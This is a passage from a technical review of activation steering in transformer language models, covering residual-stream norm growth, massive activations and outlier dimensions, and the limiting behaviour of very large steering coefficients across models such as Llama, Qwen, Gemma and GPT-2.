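A vector inserted late is weaker relative to the stream because its length is still 50 but the stream is longer. How much an early vector is diluted depends on the intervening layers, which process it while it is still a large part of their input. An MLP neuron that responds to u may also write along u. If the layers between 5 and 41 each add 2% to the component along u, that component doubles to about 102 and its share at layer 41 is 0.21. If each adds 4.5%, the component grows as fast as the stream and its share does not fall.

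Some amplification is plausible, because layers in GPT-2 XL write partly in the direction of the existing stream, and Csordás and colleagues found the same in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B. But the stream's overall direction may have little to do with u, and a layer can also write against u, in which case the dilution can be faster than the growth in norm predicts.

A vector added at an early layer can also keep affecting the model after it has become a small part of the stream. For example, layers 6 to 10 might respond to a wedding vector by writing information about guests and churches in other directions, which later layers can still use. A vector added at layer 41 has only a few layers after it that could do this.

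In an experiment on ordinary activations in GPT-2 XL, a researcher changed the model so that each sublayer received only the writes from the most recent k layers, then measured the loss, the model's prediction error. The loss was almost 9 with very small k and fell toward its normal value of 3.14 as k increased, most steeply between 10 and 25. Writes from much further back therefore seem to have little direct effect on a layer. Part of this result is automatic, however, because with k = 25 the first 25 layers lose nothing, so the change touches only about half of the model. The experiment also leaves indirect effects in place, since an early write can still affect the last layer through the recent writes that it helped to shape.

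### Growth in newer models

Later measurements confirm that the norm grows with depth, but the amount of growth differs widely between model families. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) reports that the norm grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3 8B and only 1.5 in Gemma 2 2B. A vector with η = 0.5 where the norm is smallest would have η ≈ 0.11 where it is largest in Qwen3 and 0.33 in Gemma. An adjustment for depth that works in one model can therefore be far too strong in another. The factor for GPT-2 small is about half of what the 2023 curve suggests, and the factor depends on which layers and tokens a study includes.

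Aparin and Gaintseva plotted mean norms for seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and also found that the norms rise with depth. Prompt token norms varied strongly with position, especially at the start. Generated token norms at a given layer were nearly constant across positions, at least in most of the instruction-tuned models. This is convenient for steering, which often acts on generated tokens.

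### How much norms vary within a layer

A single value of r per layer is only useful if the tokens at that layer have similar norms. The usual measure of this spread is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Aparin and Gaintseva computed it at 75% of each model's depth on ten collections of text, ranging from news and fiction to code.

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
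|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 6.0% | 365% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.0% | 140% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 8.8% | 126% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.8% | 150% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 7.7% | 221% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 7.2% | 479% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

The figures for all prompt tokens are high because they pool positions with very different typical norms, especially the starting token. At the last prompt token, norms in the Llama and Qwen models are nearly uniform. With a variation of 8%, a token whose norm is one standard deviation below the mean has an η about 9% higher than a token with the mean norm, a difference most users would never notice.

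In Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, the standard deviation of the norm across tokens is 53% of the mean. A fixed coefficient that gives η = 0.5 at the mean norm therefore gives η = 1.06 for a token one standard deviation below the mean and 0.33 for a token one standard deviation above it. The variation also depends on the text, at 17% on biomedical questions and 88% on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to the normalization that Gemma 2 applies after each sublayer.

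Architecture alone cannot explain the large variation in Gemma 2 9B's norms, because the smaller Gemma 2 2B has the same arrangement and its norms vary far less. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, measured norms at the last token of 5,918 question-answer pairs, at every layer of eight models. In Gemma 2 2B, the coefficient of variation ranged from 5.4% to 12.8% from the fourth layer onward. Aparin and Gaintseva found 51% in Gemma 2 9B on questions from the same benchmark. The two models differ in size and training, and Aparin and Gaintseva measured the end of the prompt rather than the end of the answer. Either difference could explain some of the gap.

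In the same measurements, norms in GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, vary by only 1.6% to 2.9% in the first three layers. The variation reaches 14.6% in at least one later layer, the highest value after the third layer in any of the eight models. In Llama 3.1 8B it is up to 13.4% in the first three layers and at most 8.0% afterwards, and in Qwen2.5 7B it never exceeds 4.3%. Dalili and colleagues conclude that treating activations at one layer as points on a sphere is a fair approximation, though less accurate in some layers of Gemma and GPT-OSS.

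*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports similar concentration in seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using 40 prompts for each. It attributes this to normalization at layer boundaries, which it says constrains the norm of the stream. That cannot be right as stated for a pre-norm model, which leaves the stream unnormalized. The first theory of growth is a more likely explanation. If a layer's weights largely fix the length of the vectors it adds to the stream, their lengths will be similar across tokens, so the tokens' norms stay close together as they rise.

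### Designs that limit growth

Many model designers treat the growth as a problem for training and try to restrain it, for example with the sandwich arrangement of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. If the learned gains on the normalized writes were the same in every layer, all writes would have similar lengths, and perpendicular writes would make the norm grow only as the square root of their number. But the gains can differ between layers. LayerRoPE reports that in Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B the gains on the MLP's output increase almost monotonically with depth, so later writes can still be longer.

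The evidence is mixed on whether sandwich normalization restrains growth in the residual stream. The residual stream grew more evenly in the small models that Kim and colleagues trained with it, and the norm in Gemma 2 2B grows by a factor of only 1.5. But in the LayerRoPE paper's models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, variance grew more under sandwich normalization than under plain pre-norm. Researchers can't infer the norm curve from the architecture, so they have to measure it.

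A more direct method appears in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is an open model with 501 billion parameters and 52 layers. It combines sandwich normalization with a depth-scaled residual connection, which divides the stream by the square root of the number of writes so far:

xₙ = (1/√n) Σ hₜ, summed over t = 1 to n

Here hₜ is the write of sublayer t. In practice the model computes this step by step:

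xₙ = √((n − 1)/n) xₙ₋₁ + hₙ/√n

If the writes have equal size and are perpendicular, the norm of x stays the same at every depth. Reflection AI points out that normalization cancels the division, so each sublayer reads the same input as it would without the division.

In such a model, inserting a steering vector late no longer weakens it. The stream has the same norm at layers 13 and 50, so a coefficient chosen for layer 13 would give the same η at layer 50. The vector is still diluted after it is added, because the model shrinks everything already in the stream at each step. A vector added after sublayer m keeps only √(m/n) of its length by sublayer n. If it is added after layer 13, which is sublayer 26 of 104, it has half its length at the end, while the stream's norm is unchanged. In an ordinary sum of the same writes, the vector would keep its full length but the stream's norm would double,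 so the vector's share would also be halved. The calculation assumes perpendicular writes, and writes that point along the stream would change the numbers.

Figliolia and Millidge get a much larger reduction by removing the part of each layer's write that points along the residual stream. In one comparison, their model's norm was about 120 times smaller than the standard model's. Their model also uses the final norm to set how sharply its next-token probabilities concentrate on a few tokens, so a steering vector that lengthened the final stream would make the model more confident, whatever the vector's direction. In a standard pre-norm model, the final normalization layer removes that effect.

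LayerRoPE, by contrast, treats norm growth as useful. Its design scales down what each sublayer reads and amplifies what it writes. At 1.3 billion parameters, the final stream had 4 times the variance of a pre-norm model and 94 times that of a model with sandwich normalization, so its norms were about 2 and 10 times as large. The LayerRoPE models reached a lower loss than the standard ones. In a looped model, which runs the same block of layers repeatedly, the design let the norm of the looped state reach about 10⁹, compared with about 10³ without it. This would reduce η for a steering coefficient of 100 from 0.1 to 10⁻⁷.

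### What measured norms leave open

All these studies measure residual stream norms while models run on ordinary text. Researchers can use these measurements to convert a coefficient into η at a given layer, but not to predict how the model's output will change.

It also cannot separate the effect of the norm from the effects of other changes with depth. *Control Reinforcement Learning* attributes the damage that large coefficients did in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B to the smaller norms there. But a change to an early layer also passes through more later layers, each of which can add errors of its own. Both explanations predict the observed pattern, and only a sweep at equal η would distinguish them, as with the layer comparison by Panickssery and colleagues.

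The same difficulty applies to dilution. The norm curve gives the share of the residual stream that an early vector would keep if later layers did not respond to it. To find out whether they respond, a researcher has to record the component along u at each later layer, with and without the vector added, and compare the two runs.

Nearly all tokens at a given layer of Llama or Qwen have similar norms, so ordinary text contains few examples of the same direction at very different norms. Finding no relation between norm and behaviour in such data therefore doesn't show that the norm is irrelevant. Testing this requires changing the norm deliberately while holding the direction fixed.

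## How a few very large activations change the scale

Aparin and Gaintseva found that norms in the Llama and Qwen models vary far more across all the tokens of a prompt than at its last token. A few coordinates can account for most of that difference. In many models, one or two coordinates at the starting token are thousands of times larger than a typical coordinate, and they almost entirely determine the norm that the normalization layer divides the vector by.

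A massive activation is a very large value in a single coordinate at a single token, and only a few tokens have one. An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is large at most tokens. Massive activations change how a few tokens respond to steering, and they distort any average over all tokens. An outlier dimension changes the scale at nearly every token, including those the model generates during steering.

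### Massive activations in Llama 2

Sun, Chen and colleagues gave the first systematic account of these activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They call a coordinate massive if its absolute value is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. At a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, a short sentence produced about 40,000 coordinates, of which at most four were massive. The four largest values were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2.

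The locations of the massive activations barely depend on the text. In Llama 2 7B they always occupy coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the starting token and at the first period or newline. In Llama 2 13B and GPT-2 they appear only at the starting token. In Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B they also appear at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and" or "of". Fine-tuning the models for chat left the positions and values largely unchanged, so the chat models used in steering studies have them too.

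The very large activations also appear abruptly, whereas ordinary norms grow gradually with depth. In Llama 2 7B they appear in layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. The norms of the starting tokens in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B followed a similar curve.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the model depends on these four values by changing them only in layer 2. Setting them to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 5.47 to infinity on one collection of text, and lowered average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their averages over 100 text sequences left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized coordinates did not hurt performance.

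So the model needs these values, but they don't have to vary. The test doesn't show what they do, because zeroing them removes both the coordinates themselves and the large denominator. Without that denominator, everything else at those tokens becomes roughly 100 times larger in the next sublayer's input.

One use of massive activations is to add something like a constant to the attention output. From layer 3 onward, most attention in Llama 2 7B goes to the tokens with massive activations, which researchers call attention sinks. Other tokens receive nearly the same contribution from a sink whatever the text. When Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with learned constants built into its attention, it reached the same perplexity as the standard model without developing massive activations.

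### Outlier dimensions

Dettmers and colleagues had earlier described coordinates that are large at many tokens. They call a coordinate an outlier dimension if it exceeds 6.0 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, in over 90 of 100 text sequences. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B. None of these held massive activations.

Massive activations and outlier dimensions can overlap in other models. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls outlier dimensions "residual sinks" and reports that in Qwen3 235B, coordinate 1423 is above 1,000 at the first token and also consistently large at most others. Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS have outlier dimensions but no massive activations. The largest value in the whole residual stream of Qwen3-Next is 38.5. Both models have changes to their attention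 that do the job of an attention sink in another way. Qwen3-Next has a learned gate, and GPT-OSS has learned sinks.

### The effect on the denominator

Suppose a researcher adds a vector of norm 50 to every token in a middle layer of Llama 2 7B. The starting token's activation has a norm of at least 2,622, since one coordinate alone is that large. The added vector therefore makes up less than 2% of both that activation's length and the next sublayer's input at that token.

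The norm of an ordinary token has to be estimated, because the paper reports only the magnitudes of the coordinates, which have a median of 0.2, a 90th percentile of 0.6 and a 99th percentile of 1.1. If the coordinates were normally distributed, these three values would imply norms of about 19, 23 and 27, so 25 is a reasonable guess.

| Adding a perpendicular vector of norm 50 | Starting token | Ordinary token (estimate) |
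|---|---|---|
| Norm before the addition | at least 2,622 | about 25 |
| Relative strength η | below 0.02 | about 2 |
| Part of the normalized vector along u | below 2% | about 89% |
| Original content remaining | above 99.9% | about 45% |
| Turn toward u | about 1° | about 63° |

The estimate of an ordinary norm could be too low. The paper's table also shows about a hundred coordinates of 10 or more, but not which tokens they belong to. If they were spread evenly over the ten or so tokens in the sample, an ordinary norm could be nearer 90. The vector of norm 50 would then make up about half of the normalized activation, still more than 20 times its share at the starting token.

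A large coordinate affects the text's own content in the same way as it affects a steering vector. Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, derived the size of the effect. If A is the size of the large coordinate and E is the sum of the squares of all the others, RMSNorm multiplies those others by

ρ = 1 / √(1 + A²/E)

compared with the same activation without the large coordinate. With A = 2,622 and the others at a combined norm of 25, ρ is about 0.01. For LayerNorm the formula is nearly the same, except that E is measured after subtracting the mean of the other coordinates.

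After normalization, two tokens with the same massive coordinates give the next sublayer almost identical inputs, even if their other coordinates differ. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) measured this in Llama 2 7B in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. The vectors of tokens that will develop massive activations point in varied directions before the layer where those activations arise, but the cosines between them are close to 1 after it.

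### A measurement in video models

Cheng and colleagues tested the attenuation directly, though in models that generate video by starting from noise and removing it in steps. The tokens in these models represent patches of video instead of pieces of words, but the models have normalization layers before their attention and MLP sublayers, much as language models do.

In Wan2.1-1.3B, the peak size of coordinate 1188 is about 58 times the average for the other coordinates. It is large at most tokens and largest in the first frame and at the edges of later frames. The researchers set this coordinate to chosen values in block 9, at tokens from the first frame and the edges, and measured the writes in block 10 over 100 pairs of videos.

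Setting the coordinate to zero made the writes at those tokens 1.3 to 1.5 times their normal size. Setting it to 2.5 times its maximum across tokens reduced the attention writes to 0.50 of their normal size and the MLP writes to 0.52. The writes at other tokens changed little, with the largest effect on attention.

These results agree with the formula. If writes are proportional to the content that survives normalization, a 1.3- to 1.5-fold increase implies that the squared coordinate was between 0.7 and 1.25 times E. For a coordinate 2.5 times larger, the formula predicts that writes shrink to 0.51 to 0.56 of their normal size. This calculation assumes that every selected token started near the maximum, but some started lower, and their writes would shrink more.

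The large coordinate in Wan2.1 is also much smaller, relative to the others, than the massive activations in Llama 2. At the starting token of Llama 2 7B, the other coordinates are already close to zero after normalization, so increasing the massive one further would change little.

### Do models use large values to set the scale?

Qiu and colleagues propose that this attenuation is useful to the model. By making one coordinate larger or smaller, a layer can scale the rest of a token's activation down or up for later layers. They call this outlier-driven rescaling.

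The learned gains are some of the best evidence for this effect. In one model, coordinate 304 is an outlier dimension, and its gain fell as low as 0.004 while most other gains stayed near 1. This coordinate enlarges the normalization denominator, and its gain then removes nearly all of the coordinate from the sublayer's input.

They also trained a model with a learned scaling vector in front of each normalization layer. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640, and the loss improved slightly. In a larger model with the same change, the scaling vector multiplied one coordinate by 7.19 before the division, and the gain multiplied it by 0.06 afterwards. The large value had moved out of the residual stream and into the weights, as the rescaling account predicts.

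In other experiments, the researchers trained models of 2 billion parameters and clipped the residual stream at different limits to remove the large values. Training failed with a limit of 100 or less, while a limit of 1,000 raised the final loss from 1.964 to 1.970. Models with a learned gate on attention, whose remaining large values are mainly in outlier dimensions, trained successfully even with a limit of 10, and their loss rose by only 0.003. The evidence that outlier dimensions matter for performance is therefore weaker than the evidence for massive activations.

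Two groups replaced normalization altogether and got conflicting results. Qiu and colleagues used dynamic tanh, a function that treats each coordinate separately, so a large coordinate can't shrink the others. The largest activation fell to 73, but the loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216, and training worked only at a learning rate about nine times lower. Sun, Canziani and colleagues made the same replacement in a 7-billion-parameter model and measured a perplexity of 10.0, compared with 10.1 for the standard design. They conclude that massive activations are a side effect of pre-norm and that a model can do without them. Their models differed in size and training recipe, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

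*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) presents evidence that massive activations do not come only from using one residual stream for both intermediate work and the model's answer. Its models, with 160 and 290 million parameters, split the residual stream into a working stream that layers can overwrite and a protected stream from which the model reads its answer. The larger model still developed a large coordinate in the protected stream. This coordinate was smaller than in a standard model but more concentrated at the starting token, and pressure to write less to the protected stream concentrated it further.

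Either way, a researcher steering an existing model has to account for its large activations. The disagreement matters more for future models, some of which may be trained to avoid them.

### Where massive activations arise

Steering before the layer that creates the massive activations differs from steering after it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced these activations to the MLP in layer 2 of Llama 2 7B and the MLP in layer 7 of Qwen3 8B. In some models, including Qwen2.5 7B, two early sublayers contribute. Near the end of each model, one or a few sublayers cancel the massive activations by writing values of similar size and opposite sign.

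Across seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98% of the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed in the first position. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention transforms it the same way in every prompt and moves it toward a direction to which the MLP is very sensitive. The MLP's output along the massive coordinates then grows with the square of the input's component in that direction.

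Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also found that each model they examined has a single layer where the very large activations originate. In Qwen3 4B it is layer 7. Much of the first token's length at that layer is in coordinates with large normalization gains, so the token comes out of the normalization layer longer than other tokens, and the MLP amplifies it further. After layer 7, this token's norm and direction stay nearly the same across layers and prompts.

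Mao, Chen and colleagues (*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, 2026) narrowed the trigger for massive activations to one coordinate of the MLP's normalized input. In Llama 3.2 1B it is coordinate 894, which had a value of 8.8 at the first token of one example while every other coordinate stayed below 2. When they fed the MLP random vectors with the largest value moved into coordinate 894, the output showed massive activations. Moving that value into either of two other coordinates did not produce them. They found such a coordinate in six models from four families.

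They also dispute the assumption by Sun, Canziani and colleagues that the MLP's gating function passes its input through nearly unchanged. That was roughly true in only one of the six models, Llama 2 7B. In both accounts, the output grows with the square of the trigger.

### Steering the starting token

After the layer where its massive activations first appear, the starting token should barely respond to an ordinary steering vector, because the vector is tiny compared with the token's norm. The closest evidence from language models comes from Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who found that tokens with massive activations become almost identical after normalization, even though they came from different words. An ordinary steering vector would disappear in the same way as the differences between those tokens, but the researchers did not add steering vectors.

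Adding a vector at every position should therefore work about as well as adding it at every position except the first. A researcher could check this by running both versions with the same coefficient.

Scaling the addition to each token's own norm, as Xenos and colleagues do, would give the starting token of Llama 2 7B a vector at least 1,311 long at η = 0.5. That is enough to turn the token by 27 degrees if the vector is perpendicular. The token's direction is nearly constant in ordinary text, so the model never encounters such a change there. The zeroing experiment is a reason to expect damage, though setting the massive coordinates to zero is a more drastic change.

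Before the layer where the massive activations arise, the starting token has an ordinary norm and responds to steering like any other token. Adding a vector to it there can also change the massive activations that form later. A perpendicular vector with η = 1 and no weight on the trigger coordinate would shrink that coordinate from 8.8 to about 6.2 after normalization. Because the output grows with the square of that coordinate, the massive activations would fall to about half their usual size.

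Mao and colleagues changed the trigger directly by overwriting coordinate 894 at the first token of ten sentences, then measured the share of attention that token received in the next block. The share was normally 0.89 and stayed near that for any coordinate value above about −2.5. At −7.5 and below, it fell to about 0.46, and the massive activations disappeared. A vector that only halves the massive activations should therefore leave the attention sink intact, but one with a large negative weight on the trigger coordinate could remove it. Nobody would choose such a vector on purpose, but the experiment shows that editing one coordinate of moderate size at an early layer can change how later tokens distribute their attention.

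### Average norms that overstate the usual one

Researchers often set the steering coefficient as a fraction of the average residual stream norm. If the average includes the starting token, it can be much larger than the norm at the tokens that matter.

If the average norm used to scale a steering vector includes the starting token, the vector will be too strong at ordinary tokens, and shorter prompts make the error larger. In Llama 2 7B, by the estimate above, the starting token has a norm of roughly 2,700 and ordinary tokens have norms of roughly 25. The average is then 52 over a 100-token prompt and 159 over a 20-token prompt. A researcher aiming for η = 0.5 would add a vector of norm 26 in the first case and 79 in the second. At ordinary tokens, the actual η would be about 1 and 3.2.

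One such token is enough to produce the variation that Aparin and Gaintseva measured. In a 100-token prompt, a starting token with 100 times the norm of the others gives a coefficient of variation of 495%, close to their figure for Qwen2.5 7B. A ratio of 17 gives 137%, close to their figure for Llama 3.1 8B. The ratios needed to match their figures would be different for other prompt lengths. They measured the least variation in Gemma 2 9B, which uses sandwich normalization. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that this design cut the largest activation in their models from 3,818 to 520.

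Leaving the starting token out of an average removes most of the problem in models that have massive activations only there. Some of the problem would remain in Mistral 7B, where words like "and" can also have them. The tokenizer matters too. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) recorded activations at chosen words in complete sentences and found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. A likely reason is that Llama normally puts a special token before the text and the massive activations occur there, while Qwen adds no such token, so they occur on the first word instead. Excluding special tokens from an average would then solve the problem in Llama but not in Qwen.

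### Steering vectors with weight on an outlier dimension

An outlier dimension also affects generated tokens, in proportion to the steering vector's weight on it. Suppose an ordinary token has a norm of 100, with 80 in one outlier coordinate and a combined norm of 60 in the others. A researcher adds a vector of length 40 whose part outside the outlier coordinate is perpendicular to the rest of the token's activation. The earlier formula for a stream that already points partly along u gives the following results.

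| Weight of u on the outlier coordinate | Size of the other content after normalization, compared with no steering |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 86% |
| 0 | 93% |
| −0.3 | 102% |
| −1 | 139% |

At the same η, one steering vector can weaken the rest of the activation while another strengthens it. The learned gains that Qiu and colleagues measured make this harder to notice. If the gain on the outlier coordinate is 0.004, the sublayer receives almost none of the steering vector's component there, but that component still changes the denominator.

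A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a weight of about 0.016 on any one coordinate, which would change these percentages by less than one percentage point. A difference-of-means vector can have a much larger weight on the outlier coordinate. If that coordinate averages 80 and differs by 5% between the two sets of examples, it contributes 4 to the difference. If the rest of the difference has a norm of 10, the unit vector has a weight of 0.37 on the outlier.

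Massive activations can get into a steering vector through punctuation. In Llama 2 7B, the first period or newline has a massive activation. If the examples of a behaviour tend to contain a period and their opposites don't, averaging over all tokens puts that difference into coordinates 1415 and 2533 of the steering vector. A single value of 802 adds about 40 to an average over 20 tokens, which is more than the estimated norm of a whole ordinary activation. Panickssery and colleagues avoided this by recording activations only at the answer letter.

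These effects follow from the algebra, and the video experiment confirms the part about the denominator. The evidence from steering language models is thin. Li and Subramani used difference vectors to change grammatical features, such as singular to plural, and report that steering was less effective in middle layers where a few directions held nearly all the variance. Those layers also had the largest outliers. But they judged success with a classifier trained on the activations, not by what the model wrote. They single out one exception, DeBERTa V3 Large, which they list among the models whose variance was not concentrated in this way. A more direct test would be to take one steering vector, remove its component along the outlier coordinates, rescale it to its original length and compare how the two versions affect the model's output.

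## What happens when the added vector is very large

At η = 10, a perpendicular steering vector already makes up 99.5% of the next sublayer's normalized input, so lengthening it further changes that input very little. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the outputs of later sublayers do not grow along with the vector. As the coefficient grows, the logits approach fixed values that depend on the steering vector and not on the prompt.

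### The limit and its proof

The theorem concerns steering at one layer, with a vector v that need not have length 1 and may differ between token positions. At any one position, the stream that reaches the final normalization layer is

h + αv + R(α)

Here h is the unsteered stream at the steered layer, and R(α) is the sum of all the writes that later sublayers add. R depends on α because those sublayers read the steered stream. The logits are

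logits(α) = W N(h + αv + R(α))

By the theorem, they tend to W N(v) as α goes to +∞ and to W N(−v) as α goes to −∞.

R(α) stays bounded however large α is. The output of a normalization layer cannot exceed some fixed length, whatever its input. An attention head multiplies these outputs by fixed matrices and averages the results with weights that add up to 1, so the length of its output is bounded too. An MLP's output is also bounded, because an MLP is a continuous function and its input stays within a fixed distance of zero. A model has finitely many sublayers, so their bounds add up to some number B, and R(α) is never longer than B.

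The second step uses the fact that normalization ignores length. For positive α, dividing the input by α changes nothing:

N(h + αv + R(α)) = N(v + (h + R(α))/α)

In the third step, α grows, and the fraction on the right shrinks to zero because its length is at most (‖h‖ + B)/α. The whole expression therefore tends to N(v), and multiplying by W gives the result. For negative α, the same steps give N(−v).

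The proof requires v to be nonzero at every position. Where v is zero, the final stream is h + R(α), which keeps an ordinary size and can still depend on the prompt. With LayerNorm, v must also be nonzero after its mean is subtracted. Uniform vectors, which have no effect in GPT-2, don't meet this condition. Difference-of-means vectors should meet both conditions in practice.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues state the theorem for pre-norm models. The first step also works for Gemma and OLMo 2, where normalization limits the length of each write before it is added. The theorem does not extend to post-norm models such as BERT, where normalization rescales the stream itself and later writes can be comparable in size to the steering vector.

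### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has norm 100 at the steered layer, and a researcher adds αu, where u is a unit vector and α = 10,000. Later layers then make twenty writes, each of norm 20. Even if the original stream and all the writes point the same way, their sum has norm 100 + 20 × 20 = 500. The final stream therefore points within arcsin(500/10,000), or about 3 degrees, of u.

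If the writes are instead perpendicular to one another and to both h and u, the combined norm is √(100² + 20 × 20²) ≈ 134, and the angle is smaller.

| α | η | Largest possible angle from u | Angle if everything is perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 30° | 7.6° |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.9° | 0.8° |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.3° | 0.08° |

Even 3 degrees overstates how much the prompt can matter. For every prompt, the first sublayer after the addition reads a vector within 0.6 degrees of u, so its write counts toward the 500 but is nearly the same each time. If all twenty writes were identical for two prompts, the two final streams would differ by at most 200. Each stream is at least 9,500 long, so the angle between them would be at most about 1.2 degrees.

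Steering every position with a very large vector also makes each attention head's output nearly the same whichever tokens it attends to, because the vectors it averages are nearly identical.

### Token probabilities without normalization

The same paper analyses a simplified model without normalization, to show by comparison what normalization does. This model stores one vector h for each context and computes its logits as W(h + αv), so every logit changes linearly with α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume that the model has learned the exact next-token probabilities of its training data.

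Each token z then has a number M(z), its log-odds. This is the average logarithm of the token's probability after the positive examples that went into the steering vector, minus the same average for the negative examples. Steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor and rescales the total to 1:

p(z, α) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

For example, suppose we have a joy vector and a vocabulary of three words. The log-odds are 2 for "ecstatic", 1 for "happy" and −1 for "the", and the words' initial probabilities are 1%, 9% and 90%, respectively.

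| α | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| 2 | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| 3 | 69% | 31% | 1% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0.003% |

As α increases, the probability of "happy" rises to a peak of about 52% near α = 1.7, then falls as "ecstatic" becomes more likely. The paper proves that this pattern is general in the simplified model. A token's probability rises as long as its log-odds exceed the average log-odds of the model's current distribution, and that average rises steadily with α. Every token therefore has a single peak, except those with the highest log-odds, which keep rising, and those with the lowest, which keep falling. Tokens outside the target concept peak at smaller coefficients than tokens inside it, so there is a range of coefficients in which tokens for the concept become more likely while unrelated tokens become less likely.

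As the added vector grows without limit, all the probability goes to the tokens with the highest log-odds, usually a single token. If several tie, they share the probability in the proportions set by the prompt.

A transformer's final normalization layer keeps a large steering coefficient α from putting all the probability on one token. As α grows, the logits approach a fixed limit, W N(v). If two tokens have logits of 12 and 10 in that limit, the first is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the second, and raising α further doesn't change the ratio. Without normalization, doubling α would double the part of the logit gap that comes from steering. If the whole gap came from steering, one doubling would raise the ratio from 7.4 to about 55, and a second would raise it to about 2,980.

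Peaks occur with normalization too, for a geometric reason. Consider steering after the last write with a perpendicular vector, and leave out the learned scales. If a token has logit a without steering and b in the limit, its logit in between is

(a + ηb) / √(1 + η²)

When a and b are both positive, the token's logit is largest at η = b/a. For example, a token with a = 10 and b = 5 reaches its highest logit, about 11.2, at η = 0.5. As the stream turns from h toward u, it passes closest to the tokens whose unembedding rows lie between the two directions. A token's probability also depends on the other tokens' logits, so it may peak at a different η.

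### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on a one-layer model they had trained, three sizes of GPT-2, two Gemma 3 models, three Qwen3 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They built vectors for 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and math. In the main experiments they steered a middle layer at every position in the prompt.

To measure damage, they computed cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In every model, cross-entropy was lowest near a steering coefficient α of zero, rose as α moved away from zero in either direction, and levelled off at large positive and negative values.

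The theory of the simplified model explains the bottom of the U. Close to α = 0, the increase in cross-entropy is

½ · Var(M) · α²

where Var(M) is the variance of the log-odds under the model's own predictions, averaged over contexts. No term proportional to α appears, because a perfectly trained model already sits at the minimum of its loss. In the three-word example the variance is 0.41, so α = 0.1 costs about 0.002, and doubling α costs about four times as much. The paper concludes that steering always harms overall performance.

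This conclusion holds for perfectly trained models and for averages over all text. Real models are not perfectly trained, and steering can improve their predictions on a particular kind of text. In the 2023 experiments on GPT-2 XL, adding a wedding vector lowered perplexity on sentences about weddings and barely affected it on sentences about shipping.

The flat parts of the curve come from normalization. In the simplified model, cross-entropy rises without limit. In the three-word example, it has risen by about 23 at α = 10, and each further unit of α adds 2.79. In a transformer, the next-token distribution converges to the same distribution at every position of every text as α grows, so the cross-entropy converges too.

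The damage is therefore bounded, but the bound is high. A model that predicts the same distribution everywhere does best when that distribution matches the overall frequency of each token in text, and a distribution full of joyful words does worse. For GPT-2 XL, guessing uniformly among its 50,257 tokens would give a cross-entropy of 10.8. The theorem allows the plateau to be even higher, because a distribution concentrated on a few concept words gives most ordinary words less than a uniform share.

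In a test with the evil vector, performance on MMLU also fell as the coefficient increased. MMLU questions have four choices, so random guessing scores 25%. A model that no longer responds to the question would pick the same letter each time and also score about 25%.

### Which tokens dominate

The limit W N(v) also predicts that the most likely tokens will be those whose rows in W align best with the normalized steering vector. At α = 200, the ten most likely next tokens for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and those for math included "algebra" and "Pythagorean". Here α multiplies the raw difference vector, so η is unknown. Across models and concepts, most of the eight most likely tokens at α = 200 had peaked in probability at a smaller coefficient, while a few kept rising as α increased.

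At α = −200, none of the top tokens was related to the concept. This fits the other half of the theorem. With RMSNorm, N(−v) = −N(v), so the limiting logits as α → −∞ are the negatives of those as α → +∞, and the least likely tokens at one extreme are the most likely at the other.

Steering early layers less often produced dominant tokens related to the concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had expected this, since earlier studies had found early-layer steering weaker. The proof suggests that at a huge coefficient, later layers add too little to matter, so the unembedding is applied directly to the raw vector. This could explain the result, because later layers may have to transform an early vector before its meaning shows up in the output.

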